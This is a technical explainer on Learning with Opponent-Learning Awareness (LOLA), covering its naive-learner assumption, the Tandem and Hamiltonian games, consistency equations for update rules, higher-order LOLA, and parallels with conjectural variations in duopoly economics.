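# LOLA's naive-learner assumption and consistent opponent shaping

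## What does a LOLA agent assume about the other learner?

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) is a learning rule for an agent that shares its environment with another learning agent. It comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error at the same time. The simplest rules in that field treat the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. A LOLA agent instead predicts the other agent's next learning step and chooses its own step partly to influence the other agent's. Researchers call this opponent shaping, although the "opponent" may be a partner, because the method applies to general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss.

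*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA, a rule in which an agent predicts how the other agent will learn. The LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is a simple gradient learner that makes no predictions of its own. This assumption is wrong when the other agent also uses LOLA. Work on consistent opponent shaping looks for rules that let agents predict each other correctly.

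### Differentiable games and naive learners

The usual setting for this work is the differentiable game. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-player version in which player 1 controls a vector of real numbers θ₁ and player 2 controls a vector θ₂. These parameters might be the weights of a neural network, or a few numbers that set how often the player takes each action. Each player tries to minimise its own loss, L¹(θ₁, θ₂) or L²(θ₁, θ₂), which depends on both vectors and has continuous second derivatives. (The superscripts are labels, not powers.) The original LOLA paper uses returns, which players maximise; a loss is a return with its sign reversed.

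Write ∇₁L¹ for the gradient of player 1's loss with respect to θ₁, that is, the direction in which a small change of θ₁ raises L¹ fastest. A naive learner steps the opposite way:

θ₁ ← θ₁ − α∇₁L¹(θ₁, θ₂)

The positive number α is its learning rate. The rule uses the current θ₂ and does not account for the other player's next step. This is still the standard baseline. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), for example, define a naive learner in the same way in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*.

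A simple game shows what goes wrong. Player 1 controls a number x, player 2 controls a number y, and their losses are L¹ = xy and L² = −xy. Willi and colleagues call this the Hamiltonian game. Its only equilibrium is the origin. Each naive learner takes a step that would make sense if the other player stood still, and together they move from (x, y) to (x − αy, y + αx). *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) points out that this multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + α². The players therefore spiral outwards at any learning rate.

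### How LOLA builds its step

A LOLA agent starts from a forecast. Player 1 assumes that player 2 is a naive learner and so predicts the step

s₂(θ₁, θ₂) = −α∇₂L²(θ₁, θ₂)

Here α is the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that player 1 assumes for player 2. It can differ from both player 2's real learning rate and player 1's own. The original paper uses separate symbols for the agent's own learning rate and the assumed one. Willi and colleagues use a single α for both, which shortens the algebra.

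Player 1 then inserts the forecast in its own loss, which becomes L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + s₂), the loss it would have after player 2 had moved. Finally it takes a gradient step on this new loss:

Δθ₁ = −α∇₁[L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + s₂(θ₁, θ₂))]

This is exact LOLA. Its distinctive feature is that s₂ is a function of θ₁. Player 2's gradient depends on what player 1 does, so when player 1 differentiates, its gradient includes the effect of its own parameters on player 2's predicted step.

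The other common version first replaces the new loss by a first-order Taylor approximation, L¹ + (∇₂L¹)ᵀs₂, which is accurate when the predicted step is small. Differentiating that gives Taylor LOLA:

Δθ₁ = −α[∇₁L¹ + (∇₁₂L¹)s₂ + (∇₁s₂)ᵀ∇₂L¹]

where ∇₁₂ stands for the matrix of mixed second derivatives, one in θ₁ and one in θ₂. The three terms do different jobs.

- The gradient term, ∇₁L¹, is what a naive learner would use.
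- The middle term, (∇₁₂L¹)s₂, corrects player 1's gradient for the place where player 2 is about to be. It involves anticipation but no influence.
- The shaping term, (∇₁s₂)ᵀ∇₂L¹, comes from differentiating through the prediction. It combines the way player 2's step responds to θ₁ with the effect of player 2's parameters on player 1's loss.

Substituting s₂ = −α∇₂L² makes the dependence on the look-ahead rate visible:

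Δθ₁ = −α∇₁L¹ + α²(∇₁₂L¹)∇₂L² + α²(∇₁₂L²)∇₂L¹

The gradient term carries one factor of α and the other two carry α². With a very small α, then, LOLA is almost naive learning, and a larger α gives shaping more weight. (The word "exact" has a second use in this literature. In the original paper, "LOLA-Ex" means LOLA with exactly computed derivatives rather than derivatives estimated from sampled play; it still relies on the Taylor approximation.)

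That original paper also left out the middle term. Foerster and colleagues wanted to focus on shaping the other's learning, so they ignored the dependence of ∇₂L¹ on θ₁ when differentiating and left the effect of including it to future work. Soon afterwards, *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) showed how to estimate derivatives of any order from sampled play, which let its agents directly optimise the return after the other's step without a Taylor expansion. This kept every dependency, including the middle term. Letcher and colleagues restored the term explicitly in the Taylor formula, and Willi and colleagues follow them. Keeping the middle term but removing the shaping term gives a different rule, LookAhead, which Zhang and Lesser published in 2010 and which predicts the other's step without trying to change it.

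The Hamiltonian game shows that the missing term can matter. Suppose player 1 uses LOLA and player 2 is naive, so that player 1 has the right model of its opponent. The predicted step for y is αx, and player 1's new loss is x(y + αx) = xy + αx². Its gradient is y + 2αx: y from the gradient term, αx from the middle term and αx from the shaping term. (Exact and Taylor LOLA agree here because L¹ is linear in y.) Both players now move at once, to

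(x − αy − 2α²x, y + αx)

For α between 0 and 1, the eigenvalues show that the pair spirals in to the origin, with the distance shrinking in the long run by a factor of √(1 − α²) per step. If player 1 drops the middle term, as in the original paper, its gradient is y + αx. The eigenvalues then have size 1, and the players circle the origin on an ellipse. Dropping the shaping term instead would have the same effect, since the two terms are equal in this game. One LOLA agent can therefore stabilise a game that two naive learners cannot, but in this case it needs both corrections.

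The formula also contains an assumption about timing. By differentiating s₂ with respect to θ₁, player 1 treats player 2's coming step as a response to the parameters player 1 is choosing now. Letcher and colleagues note that this is inaccurate, because player 2 cannot observe those parameters until the following step. So even against a naive learner, LOLA with the right α gets the size of the coming step right but expects player 2's reaction one step too early.

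### Where learning should come to rest

To judge a learning rule, we need to define a good place for it to stop. With a single loss this is a local minimum, and with several losses it is traditionally a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own parameters. But some Nash equilibria are poor places to stop. Letcher and colleagues give the example L¹ = L² = xy, where one player controls x and the other controls y. At the origin, neither player can reduce its loss by moving alone, but if x rises while y falls, both losses decrease without limit.

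They prefer the stable fixed point. In plain words, it is a point where each player's own gradient is zero and where, if both players drift slightly away, their naive gradient steps do not point further outwards. In symbols, collect the two gradients as ξ = (∇₁L¹, ∇₂L²) and let H, the game's Hessian, be the matrix of derivatives of ξ. Its top row of blocks is ∇₁₁L¹, ∇₁₂L¹ and its bottom row is ∇₂₁L², ∇₂₂L². A point θ̄ is a stable fixed point if

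ξ(θ̄) = 0 and H(θ̄) ⪰ 0

where H ⪰ 0 (positive semi-definite) means that vᵀHv ≥ 0 for every vector v. With one player, H is the ordinary Hessian and this is the familiar second-derivative condition for a minimum. With two players H is generally not symmetric, because its rows come from different losses.

The origin of L¹ = L² = xy fails the test because vᵀHv = −2 for v = (1, −1). The origin of the Hamiltonian game passes, since vᵀHv = 0 for every v, but naive learners still spiral away from it, so passing the test does not guarantee convergence. Letcher and colleagues also require H to be invertible in their convergence proof, because even with a single loss, a point with zero gradient and a singular Hessian could be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle.

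### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard test of whether shaping does anything useful is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round both players choose, at the same time, to cooperate or to defect. The original LOLA paper uses these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

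Defecting earns a player one point more in that round whatever the other player does, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The game repeats indefinitely, and each round counts 0.96 times as much as the one before, which is equivalent to a 4% chance that play ends after any given round.

Players remember only the previous round, so five probabilities describe a player completely: its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes (both cooperated, only it cooperated, only the other did, neither did). Each probability comes from an unrestricted real parameter through the sigmoid function, which maps real numbers to values between 0 and 1. Because this description is so small, one can calculate the expected discounted return in closed form, along with all the derivatives that LOLA needs.

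Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for this game, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a player who always cooperates gets −1 per round. Always defecting gets the player 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, or −1.92 per round after discounting and normalising. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) explain in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that a self-interested player facing tit-for-tat does best to cooperate throughout.

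Naive learners rarely get that far. In the original experiments, pairs of naive learners with exact gradients averaged −1.98 per round at the end of 50 training runs, almost the payoff for unconditional defection. Those players had only five parameters each, but *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that naive multi-agent training also drives language models to greedy play in every social dilemma tested.

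If player 1 answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, cooperating becomes in its partner's own interest, so the partner's gradient moves it towards cooperation. The shaping term includes the benefit to player 1 of that later cooperation, which a naive gradient leaves out.

The original paper tested this against a naive learner, the opponent that LOLA assumes. Two naive learners scored −1.99 each. When one of them switched to LOLA, it scored −1.28 and the remaining naive learner scored −1.54. Both did better, and the LOLA agent gained more, but neither reached the −1 of steady cooperation.

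### What the agent has to know

The formula requires player 1 to know three things about the other player. Player 1 needs the other player's current parameters, θ₂, to evaluate any of the terms. It needs the other player's loss to compute ∇₂L² and ∇₁₂L², and the other player's learning rule, including a learning rate, to write down s₂. Lee and colleagues list the same three requirements for LOLA and several of its successors.

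In their original paper, Foerster and colleagues relaxed the requirement that the agent know the other learner's parameters. Their agent can watch the other's actions, fit the policy that makes those actions most likely, and use the fitted parameters in place of θ₂. Zhao and colleagues found a flaw in this method: many different parameter vectors can produce identical behaviour, especially in neural networks, and LOLA's step depends on which of them the agent assumes. In their demonstration, two sets of network weights with the same starting policy led to very different policies after a single LOLA update.

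*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* calls LOLA impractical for language models because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. That is true of an implementation that writes out the whole matrix of mixed second derivatives, but the update only needs such matrices multiplied by vectors. The *DiCE* paper by Foerster and colleagues describes how to compute these products without building the matrix. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) objects that estimates of higher-order derivatives are noisy and that LOLA accounts for only the immediate effect on the other's learning. These problems seem harder to fix. *DiCE* can unroll several of the opponent's learning steps instead of one, but it still assumes that each step is naive.

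Opponent modelling does not help with that last assumption either. Player 1 can estimate the other player's current policy from observed actions, but LOLA still assumes that the other player will update it by −α∇₂L².

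## What goes wrong when both agents use LOLA?

When two LOLA agents learn together, each wrongly predicts that the other will take a naive gradient step. Each agent adds a middle term and a shaping term to its own update but leaves both out when it predicts the other's. This is why Willi and colleagues call LOLA inconsistent.

How much harm the mistake does depends on the game.

### Two riders on a tandem

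Letcher and colleagues built the Tandem game to show LOLA failing. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle, facing opposite ways. They put forces x and y into their pedals, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. The bicycle moves coherently only if x is close to −y, so both riders pay a penalty of (x + y)². But pedalling forwards is easier, so each rider also gets a bonus for doing it:

L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x

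L² = (x + y)² − 2y

Each player's own gradient is 2(x + y) − 2, which is zero exactly when x + y = 1. All four entries of the Hessian equal 2, so vᵀHv = 2(v₁ + v₂)², which is never negative. Every point on the line x + y = 1 is therefore a stable fixed point. The Hessian is singular because moving along the line changes neither gradient. On the line, the losses are 1 − 2x and 2x − 1, which sum to zero and are both zero at x = y = 0.5.

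The riders' total loss is 2(x + y)² − 2(x + y), which is lowest at x + y = 0.5. At x = y = 0.25, for instance, each has a loss of −0.25. So on the line both riders are already pedalling too hard for their common good, and one might hope that shaping would get them to ease off.

It does the opposite. With exact LOLA, α = 0.1 and both players starting at 0.5, the calculation for player 1 is as follows.

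1. Player 1 predicts player 2's step: s₂ = −0.1 × [2(x + y) − 2] = 0.2 − 0.2(x + y). At x + y = 1 this is 0, so player 1 expects player 2 to stand still.
2. It inserts the prediction in its own loss, which becomes (x + y + s₂)² − 2x = [0.8(x + y) + 0.2]² − 2x.
3. It differentiates with respect to x and gets 1.6 × [0.8(x + y) + 0.2] − 2. At x + y = 1 this is 1.6 − 2 = −0.4.
4. It multiplies by −0.1 and moves x by +0.04.

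The game is symmetric, so player 2 does the same sum. It expects player 1 to stand still and moves y by +0.04.

The whole step comes from the shaping term. The gradient term is zero at a fixed point, and the middle term is zero because the predicted step is zero. The shaping term reflects player 1's belief that each unit it adds to x will make player 2 withdraw by 0.2, and that each unit of withdrawal will lower player 1's loss by 2. Exact LOLA, Taylor LOLA and the original 2018 rule without the middle term all take the same step here. As Letcher and colleagues show, the shaping term has the same value everywhere on the line, so LOLA agents do not stay at any of these stable fixed points.

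Player 1 moves to 0.54 because it expects player 2 to respond by retreating 0.008, which would lower player 1's loss from 0 to about −0.015. But player 2 has also moved to 0.54, so both losses rise to about 0.086. At the next step, each player expects the other to retreat by 0.016, but both advance by a further 0.030. They eventually settle away from the line, with higher losses for both.

The same push would benefit player 1 if player 2 really were naive. A naive player 2 lowers y whenever x + y is above 1, and player 1 keeps raising x. With α = 0.1, the two approach a steady drift in which x rises and y falls by about 0.024 per step. Player 1's loss then falls without limit while player 2's rises. The LOLA step thus exploits a naive learner effectively, but it backfires in self-play because the other player is trying the same thing.

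### Wrong forecasts can still lead to good results

The Hamiltonian game, L¹ = xy and L² = −xy, is a case where the error helps. Two LOLA agents move from (x, y) to

(x − αy − 2α²x, y + αx − 2α²y)

Player 1 predicts that y will move by αx, but it actually moves by αx − 2α²y. The extra term pulls y towards the origin, where both players should end up. The squared distance from the origin is multiplied by (1 − 2α²)² + α² at each step. At α = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 1.5% per step, even though both agents have the wrong model of each other. When a LOLA agent meets a naive learner and predicts its step correctly, the distance shrinks by a long-run average of only 0.5% per step.

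In the best-known example, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues ran LOLA against itself 50 times with exact gradients. They report tit-for-tat play in 81% of cases and a mean reward of −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of steady cooperation and far above the −1.98 of pairs of naive learners.

The reward is easier to interpret than the percentage. The same table gives naive learners a tit-for-tat rate of 20.8%, but if a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated through tit-for-tat, their mean reward would have been about −1.8. The percentage evidently does not count cooperating pairs.

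LOLA agents also outperformed naive learners when both estimated their gradients from sampled play. LOLA's mean reward fell somewhat, to −1.17, and varied more between runs, while naive learners stayed at −1.98. In iterated matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, pairs using exact gradients reached the equilibrium of random play 98.8% of the time with LOLA and never with naive learning.

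Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, which needs neural-network policies. A red and a blue agent move around a grid and get one point for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. If both agents pick up every coin they can, each has an expected score of zero. Naive learners did this, while pairs of LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. That share fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour.

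Lee and colleagues recently replicated the main result before using LOLA as a baseline. They reran the prisoner's dilemma experiment with exact gradients and the original payoffs, and got −1.04 for LOLA pairs and −1.98 for naive pairs. This confirms the result in its original, favourable setting. In their own tournament, they used a version of LOLA that fits a model of the other agent's policy to observed actions. When this version played a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, its average reward was only 43% of the way from the worst entrant's self-play result to the best entrant's. That average covers all 50 matches of learning, so it is not directly comparable with rewards at the end of training.

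The false assumption does little damage in the prisoner's dilemma but a lot in Tandem, probably because the players' demands are compatible in the first game but not in the second. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent wants its partner to cooperate and can encourage this by rewarding cooperation. A LOLA partner still partly follows its own gradient, so the reward still works on it, and both agents can get what they want at once. In Tandem, each rider pushes forward to make the other back off, and they can't both succeed.

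### Does a better model of the other agent pay?

If LOLA gains by predicting a naive learner, an agent might gain more by predicting LOLA. The opponent could then predict that agent, and so on. Foerster and colleagues tested the first step with second-order LOLA, which assumes that the other agent uses ordinary LOLA. This requires third derivatives of the return, which are manageable to compute in the prisoner's dilemma because the return has an exact formula.

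The table shows the rewards per round, with the row player's first.

| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

LOLA beats naive learning against all three opponents. An agent facing a LOLA learner, for example, gets −1.04 with LOLA and −1.54 with naive learning.

More surprisingly, a second-order agent does worse against a LOLA agent than another LOLA agent does, even though only the second-order agent has the right model of its partner. It scores −1.17 per round, compared with −1.04 for the LOLA agent, and its partner also scores 0.10 less than it would with a LOLA agent. Against a naive learner, LOLA has the correct model and does better, as expected, scoring −1.28 to the second-order agent's −1.46.

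In this game with these settings, an agent whose partner uses LOLA has no reason to switch to the next higher order of LOLA. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that mutual LOLA may be a stable equilibrium among local, gradient-based learning rules. They did not claim a proof, and noted that an adversary using global search might still exploit LOLA.

The evidence for any broader claim is thin. The comparison used only one step size, 0.5. The terms that distinguish second-order LOLA from LOLA carry a factor of α³, so their weight relative to the rest of the update changes with the look-ahead rate, and the ranking might change too. The published table gives no standard deviations and no result for two second-order agents playing each other. If such a pair scored better than −1.14 each, neither agent would gain by switching back to LOLA, and mutual second-order LOLA would be another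 equilibrium among the three rules. If they scored better than −1.04 each, both would prefer it to mutual LOLA.

The experiment also did not test consistency. When a second-order agent meets a LOLA agent, the second-order agent predicts its partner's learning rule correctly, but the LOLA agent still assumes that its partner is a naive learner. Two second-order agents would each mistake the other for a LOLA agent, repeating the original error one level up.

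### The hypothesis that inconsistency is to blame

The Tandem game suggests that LOLA agents push too hard because neither accounts for the other pushing as well. Letcher (2018) gave an early version of this explanation in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford. He points out that LOLA does not preserve the fixed points of a game and can end up with worse losses for everyone. He says this "stems partly from the assumption that other agents are naive". That assumption fails when LOLA agents play each other, and they behave in a way he calls "arrogant".

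Letcher and colleagues later gave a similar explanation of the two riders' behavior. Each accelerates to make the other comply and expects a response, while the other does the same. But mathematically, they attribute the failure to the shaping term, which need not vanish at a fixed point. Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), scales this term down where necessary and keeps the naive model of the opponent.

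Willi and colleagues cite both works for the hypothesis that inconsistency causes the arrogance, which in turn causes the loss of stable fixed points. In places they omit the thesis's qualifier "partly" and so state the hypothesis more strongly than the thesis does.

The Tandem numbers offer some support. Suppose player 1 knew that player 2 would advance by 0.04 whatever player 1 did. Player 1's gradient at x = 0.5 would then be 2 × 1.04 − 2 = 0.08, so it would move back by 0.008 instead of forward.

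There is also reason for doubt, because in the same example a LOLA agent leaves the line x + y = 1 even when its partner really is naive. At x = y = 0.5, it correctly predicts that the partner will stand still, but moves by 0.04 anyway to influence the partner's later steps. A correct forecast of the coming step is therefore not enough to keep it at a stable fixed point. An agent that also knew its partner was trying to shape it might or might not stop moving. Finding out requires a pair of rules that predict each other correctly, which Willi and colleagues, including Letcher, later constructed.

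## When are two update rules consistent with each other?

A LOLA agent's update correctly accounts for how a naive learner updates. For the same to hold in self-play, each player's rule must be the LOLA step against the rule the other player actually uses. Willi and colleagues wrote this requirement as a pair of equations.

### The consistency equations

An update function takes both players' current parameters and returns the step that one player makes. Call player 1's update function f₁ and player 2's f₂. They are consistent at look-ahead rate α if, for all θ₁ and θ₂,

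f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = −α∇₁[L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))]

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = −α∇₂[L²(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂)]

Under the first equation, player 1's step must equal −α times the gradient, with respect to player 1's parameters, of player 1's loss after player 2 has made its real step. This gradient includes the effect of player 1's parameters on player 2's step. The equation differs from exact LOLA only in using player 2's true rule, f₂, in place of the naive step −α∇₂L². The second equation is the same with the players swapped.

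Willi and colleagues also describe this as a fixed point. They define a LOLA operator, Ψ, which takes any pair of update functions and returns the two LOLA steps against them. Given a pair that never moves, Ψ returns naive learning. Given naive learning it returns LOLA, and given LOLA it returns second-order LOLA. In each case what comes out generally differs from what went in, which is why agents of these types mispredict their own kind. A consistent pair is one that Ψ leaves unchanged:

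Ψ(f₁, f₂) = (f₁, f₂)

If higher and higher orders of LOLA settle down to a limit, that limit is such a pair, under mild conditions. (A fixed point of Ψ is a pair of rules. A stable fixed point of the game is a pair of parameter vectors, and the two ideas are separate.)

The unknowns in these equations are whole functions, and their derivatives appear too. The chain rule brings this out:

f₁ = −α[∇₁L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) + (∇₁f₂)ᵀ∇₂L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)]

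So player 1 needs both the size of player 2's coming step and ∇₁f₂, the rate at which that step would change if θ₁ were slightly different. Player 2 needs the corresponding slope of f₁. These slopes depend on the values of f₁ and f₂ at neighbouring parameter settings, so the equations can't be solved one setting at a time. They are partial differential equations, which often have many solutions.

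### Two solutions in Tandem

In the Tandem game, the losses are L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x and L² = (x + y)² − 2y. With s = x + y and α = 1, we can look for a rule of the form f = ms + k that both players can use.

1. Player 1 adds player 2's step to y, so that the sum x + y becomes (1 + m)s + k.
2. Its loss after that step is [(1 + m)s + k]² − 2x.
3. Differentiating with respect to x and reversing the sign gives 2 − 2(1 + m)[(1 + m)s + k].
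4. For the rule to be consistent, this has to equal ms + k for every s. Matching the terms in s gives m = −2(1 + m)², and matching the constants gives k = 2 − 2(1 + m)k.

The equation for m is quadratic, with roots −1/2 and −2. The matching values of k are 1 and −2. That leaves two rules:

f = 1 − s/2

f = −2s − 2

The game is symmetric, so the second equation also holds. Willi and colleagues use this pair of solutions to prove that consistent update functions are not always unique, even among linear functions.

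The two rules lead to very different play. If both riders use the first, the new sum is s + 2(1 − s/2) = 2. They reach it in one step from any starting point and then stop, although the game has no stable fixed point at that sum. If both use the second, the new sum is s + 2(−2s − 2) = −3s − 4, which stays constant only if it starts at exactly s = −1. Starting from s = 1, it goes to −7, then 17, then −55, and the shared penalty (x + y)² climbs from 1 to 3,025 in three steps, even though every forecast along the way is correct.

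Is there a reason to prefer the first rule, apart from its better behaviour? One way to find out is to vary α. Willi and colleagues give both solutions for any positive α. In the notation used here they are

m = [−1 − 4α ± √(1 + 8α)] / 4α, k = 2α(1 + m)

with the plus sign for the first rule and the minus sign for the second. Putting in numbers gives these steps:

| α | Naive learning | First consistent rule | Second consistent rule |
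|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 2s | 1 − 0.5s | −2 − 2s |
| 0.1 | 0.2 − 0.2s | 0.171 − 0.146s | −1.171 − 6.854s |
| 0.01 | 0.02 − 0.02s | 0.0196 − 0.0192s | −1.020 − 51.98s |

As α shrinks, the first rule approaches naive learning, just as LOLA does, because an agent that expects the other to barely move has little to correct for. The second rule's slope instead grows roughly as 1/(2α), so its steps get larger as α shrinks. Each agent makes a huge step because it expects a huge and very sensitive step from the other. The second pair also diverges at every α, while the first always converges. A sensible test for a consistent rule is therefore whether it approaches naive learning as α goes to zero. The definition of consistency doesn't include this test, so one has to add it.

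### How much freedom the equations leave

The two rules are not the only consistent ones in Tandem. At α = 1, direct substitution shows that the equations also hold for

f₁ = c − s/2, f₂ = 2 − c − s/2

with any number c. The choice c = 1 gives back the first rule. With c = 2, the sum still goes to 2 in one step, but the riders don't stop. From then on player 1 adds 1 to x at every step and player 2 takes 1 off y. Player 1's loss falls without limit and player 2's rises without limit, and both predict each other perfectly throughout. Rules that treat x and y separately give similar families at other look-ahead rates. At α = 1/2, for instance, player 1 can go straight to any number c as long as player 2 goes straight to 1 − c.

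This freedom comes from the derivatives in the equations. With one parameter per player, the first equation can be rearranged into a formula for the slope of f₂ in the x direction, and the second into a formula for the slope of f₁ in the y direction, wherever each player's parameter affects the other's loss. One can then choose the values of f₂ along a line of constant x and the values of f₁ along a line of constant y, and integrate outwards. Consistent pairs are therefore plentiful near most points. But the definition requires a pair that works at all parameters, and a solution built this way may fail further out. Willi and colleagues list the existence of solutions in general games as an open question. They find a single linear solution in the Hamiltonian game, so the number of solutions depends on the game and on the class of functions allowed.

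Non-uniqueness is also a practical problem. Consistency is a property of a pair of rules, and a rule from one consistent pair may not be consistent with a rule from another. Suppose two agents independently solve the Tandem equations at α = 1, and player 1 finds the first rule while player 2 finds the second. At s = 1, player 1 expects its partner to take a step of +0.5, but the partner takes a step of −4. Both agents solved the equations correctly, yet their forecasts are at least as wrong as those of two LOLA agents. To predict each other, they must also agree on which solution to use. Likewise, an agent that uses a consistent rule against a naive learner models its opponent incorrectly.

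Consistency also depends on the version of LOLA. Willi and colleagues define it separately for Taylor LOLA, whose approximate loss is linear in the other player's step. This makes the quadratic equation for m linear. In Tandem at α = 1, f = 2/3 − 2s/5 is then the only rule of the form ms + k that is consistent for both players, and the runaway rule is no longer a solution.

### What the definition leaves out

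Consistency requires only that each player forecast the other's step correctly, not that either step be a good one. Each agent still moves by a fixed multiple of a gradient, which may be too far or not far enough. The definition also doesn't rule out the drifting pair above or favour outcomes that both players like.

Player 1 also considers only its loss after player 2's next move and ignores later updates by either player, even though both keep updating in self-play. Consistency also doesn't fix the timing error that Letcher and colleagues noticed in LOLA. Player 1 now knows the true slope of player 2's rule, but still expects the reaction one step too early.

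The equations are also limited to a single learning rate α for both agents. They could use two different rates, but each agent would then have to know the other's. Willi and colleagues consider only two players and leave the three-player case to future work. With three players, each agent's loss would depend on the steps of two others, and each of those steps would respond to the remaining players as well.

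### The same idea in economics

Economists had already worked on a similar problem in duopoly theory, the study of markets with two sellers. How much a firm should produce depends on how it thinks its rival will react. A firm's conjectural variation is the amount it believes its rival's output will change for each unit of change in its own. Cournot's model sets this to zero. Bresnahan (1981), in *Duopoly models with consistent conjectures*, proposed instead that the belief should be correct, meaning that it matches the slope of the rival's actual reaction function around the equilibrium. Müller and Normann (2005), in *Conjectural Variations and Evolutionary Stability*, trace this definition back to Leontief in 1936.

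*An Experimental Test of the Consistent-Conjectures Hypothesis* (Holt, 1982) gives a simple case. Two firms make the same product at zero cost, and the price is A − B(q₁ + q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs. Suppose each believes that if it makes one more unit, the other will change its output by λ. Firm 1's most profitable output is then (A/B − q₂)/(2 + λ). This falls by 1/(2 + λ) for each extra unit firm 2 makes, so the belief is correct if λ = −1/(2 + λ), and the only solution is λ = −1. Each firm then expects its rival to cancel out any change in its output, so it expects to be able to produce more without lowering the price, and total output rises until the price is zero. The consistency condition fixes total output but not how the firms divide it, much as the equations in Tandem at α = 1 fix the sum of the two constants but not the constants themselves.

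In both theories, the unknown is a response, the equations contain its slope, and a solution is a pair of responses that match the beliefs behind them. Both can also have more than one solution. Müller and Normann get two candidate slopes in their duopoly model and discard one because it would minimise a firm's profit. That check doesn't eliminate either rule in Tandem, because the second derivative of player 1's predicted loss, 2(1 + m)², is positive for both. Possajennikov's *Evolutionary Stability of Constant Consistent Conjectures* (2004) considers only beliefs with a constant slope, because beliefs that vary with the firms' choices can support many outcomes. *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) shows that every outcome satisfies a more general definition that Bresnahan gave in 1983.

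Bresnahan's firms choose the best output given their beliefs, whereas LOLA agents take a gradient step of limited size, and the look-ahead rate has no counterpart in the duopoly model. A firm's conjecture links its own output to its rival's around an equilibrium. An update function gives a step from every setting of the parameters, so it describes the whole course of learning, even if it never reaches an equilibrium. Müller and Normann quote Daughety, who in 1985 called conjectural variations ad hoc because no model explained where they came from. That objection applies differently to learning algorithms, because the belief is about an update rule that exists as code and that another agent could in principle inspect.

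Economists have tested whether people behave as consistent conjectures predict, with mixed results. Holt paired 24 students in a market where collusion would give a total output of 12, Cournot's model 16 and consistent conjectures 24. Final outputs were typically between 14 and 16, and no pair ended above 21. Later work by Müller and Normann suggests that this market may be a poor test. In their model, firms with different conjectures compete and the more profitable conjectures spread. Consistent conjectures generally prevail, but not when firms choose quantities of identical products at constant cost, as Holt's students did. More recently, Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, cite *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) as showing that the concept models people's interactions with adaptive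 machines well.

*Opponent Anticipation via Conjectural Variations*, a 2019 workshop paper by Chasnov, Fiez and Ratliff, connected this tradition to gradient learning. In its framework, each player has a conjecture about how the other learns and differentiates its own loss through that conjecture. If a player expects its opponent to keep its parameters fixed, the result is naive learning, and if it expects a gradient step, the result is LOLA's shaping term. The framework also covers LookAhead, SOS and CGD. Its equilibrium doesn't require the conjectures to be true, however. Willi and colleagues added that requirement three years later, without citing the economic literature.

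Calderone and colleagues do impose it, for players who choose best responses in games with quadratic costs, but they warn that even there a consistent equilibrium may not exist. When each player controls a single number, the equations for the slopes have two solutions, as in Tandem. To choose between them, Calderone and colleagues let each player repeatedly replace its conjecture with the other's best response to its own, and ask which solution this process approaches. Usually one solution attracts nearby conjectures and the other repels them. Higher-order LOLA follows the corresponding procedure for LOLA by applying Ψ repeatedly.

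## Does reasoning to higher orders give consistent rules?

Higher-order LOLA (HOLA) applies the operator Ψ over and over, so that each order is the LOLA step against the order below. The hope is that the agents' mistakes about each other shrink along the way. Willi and colleagues define it by the recursion

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₁[L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)]

h₂ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₂[L²(θ₁ + h₁ⁿ, θ₂)]

Here h₁ⁿ is player 1's step at order n (n is an index, not an exponent). The recursion starts by assuming the opponent never moves, so order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is exact LOLA.

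An agent of order n assumes its partner has order n − 1. In self-play both agents have order n, so this assumption is wrong for every n. But if the steps of neighbouring orders become almost equal as n grows, the error hardly matters. When the steps converge for all parameter values, Willi and colleagues call the limit iLOLA, for infinite-order LOLA.

In the Tandem game with α = 0.1 they do converge, and quickly. Writing s for x + y as before, both players take these steps:

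| Order | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.2000 − 0.2000s |
| 1 (LOLA) | 0.1680 − 0.1280s |
| 2 | 0.1707 − 0.1521s |
| 3 | 0.1711 − 0.1438s |
| Limit (iLOLA) | 0.1708 − 0.1459s |

At s = 2, a LOLA agent misjudges another LOLA agent's step by 0.112, while an order-3 agent misjudges another order-3 agent's step by only 0.017. As the order increases, the rules converge to one of the two consistent rules found earlier by solving the equations directly, the one that approaches naive learning as α shrinks.

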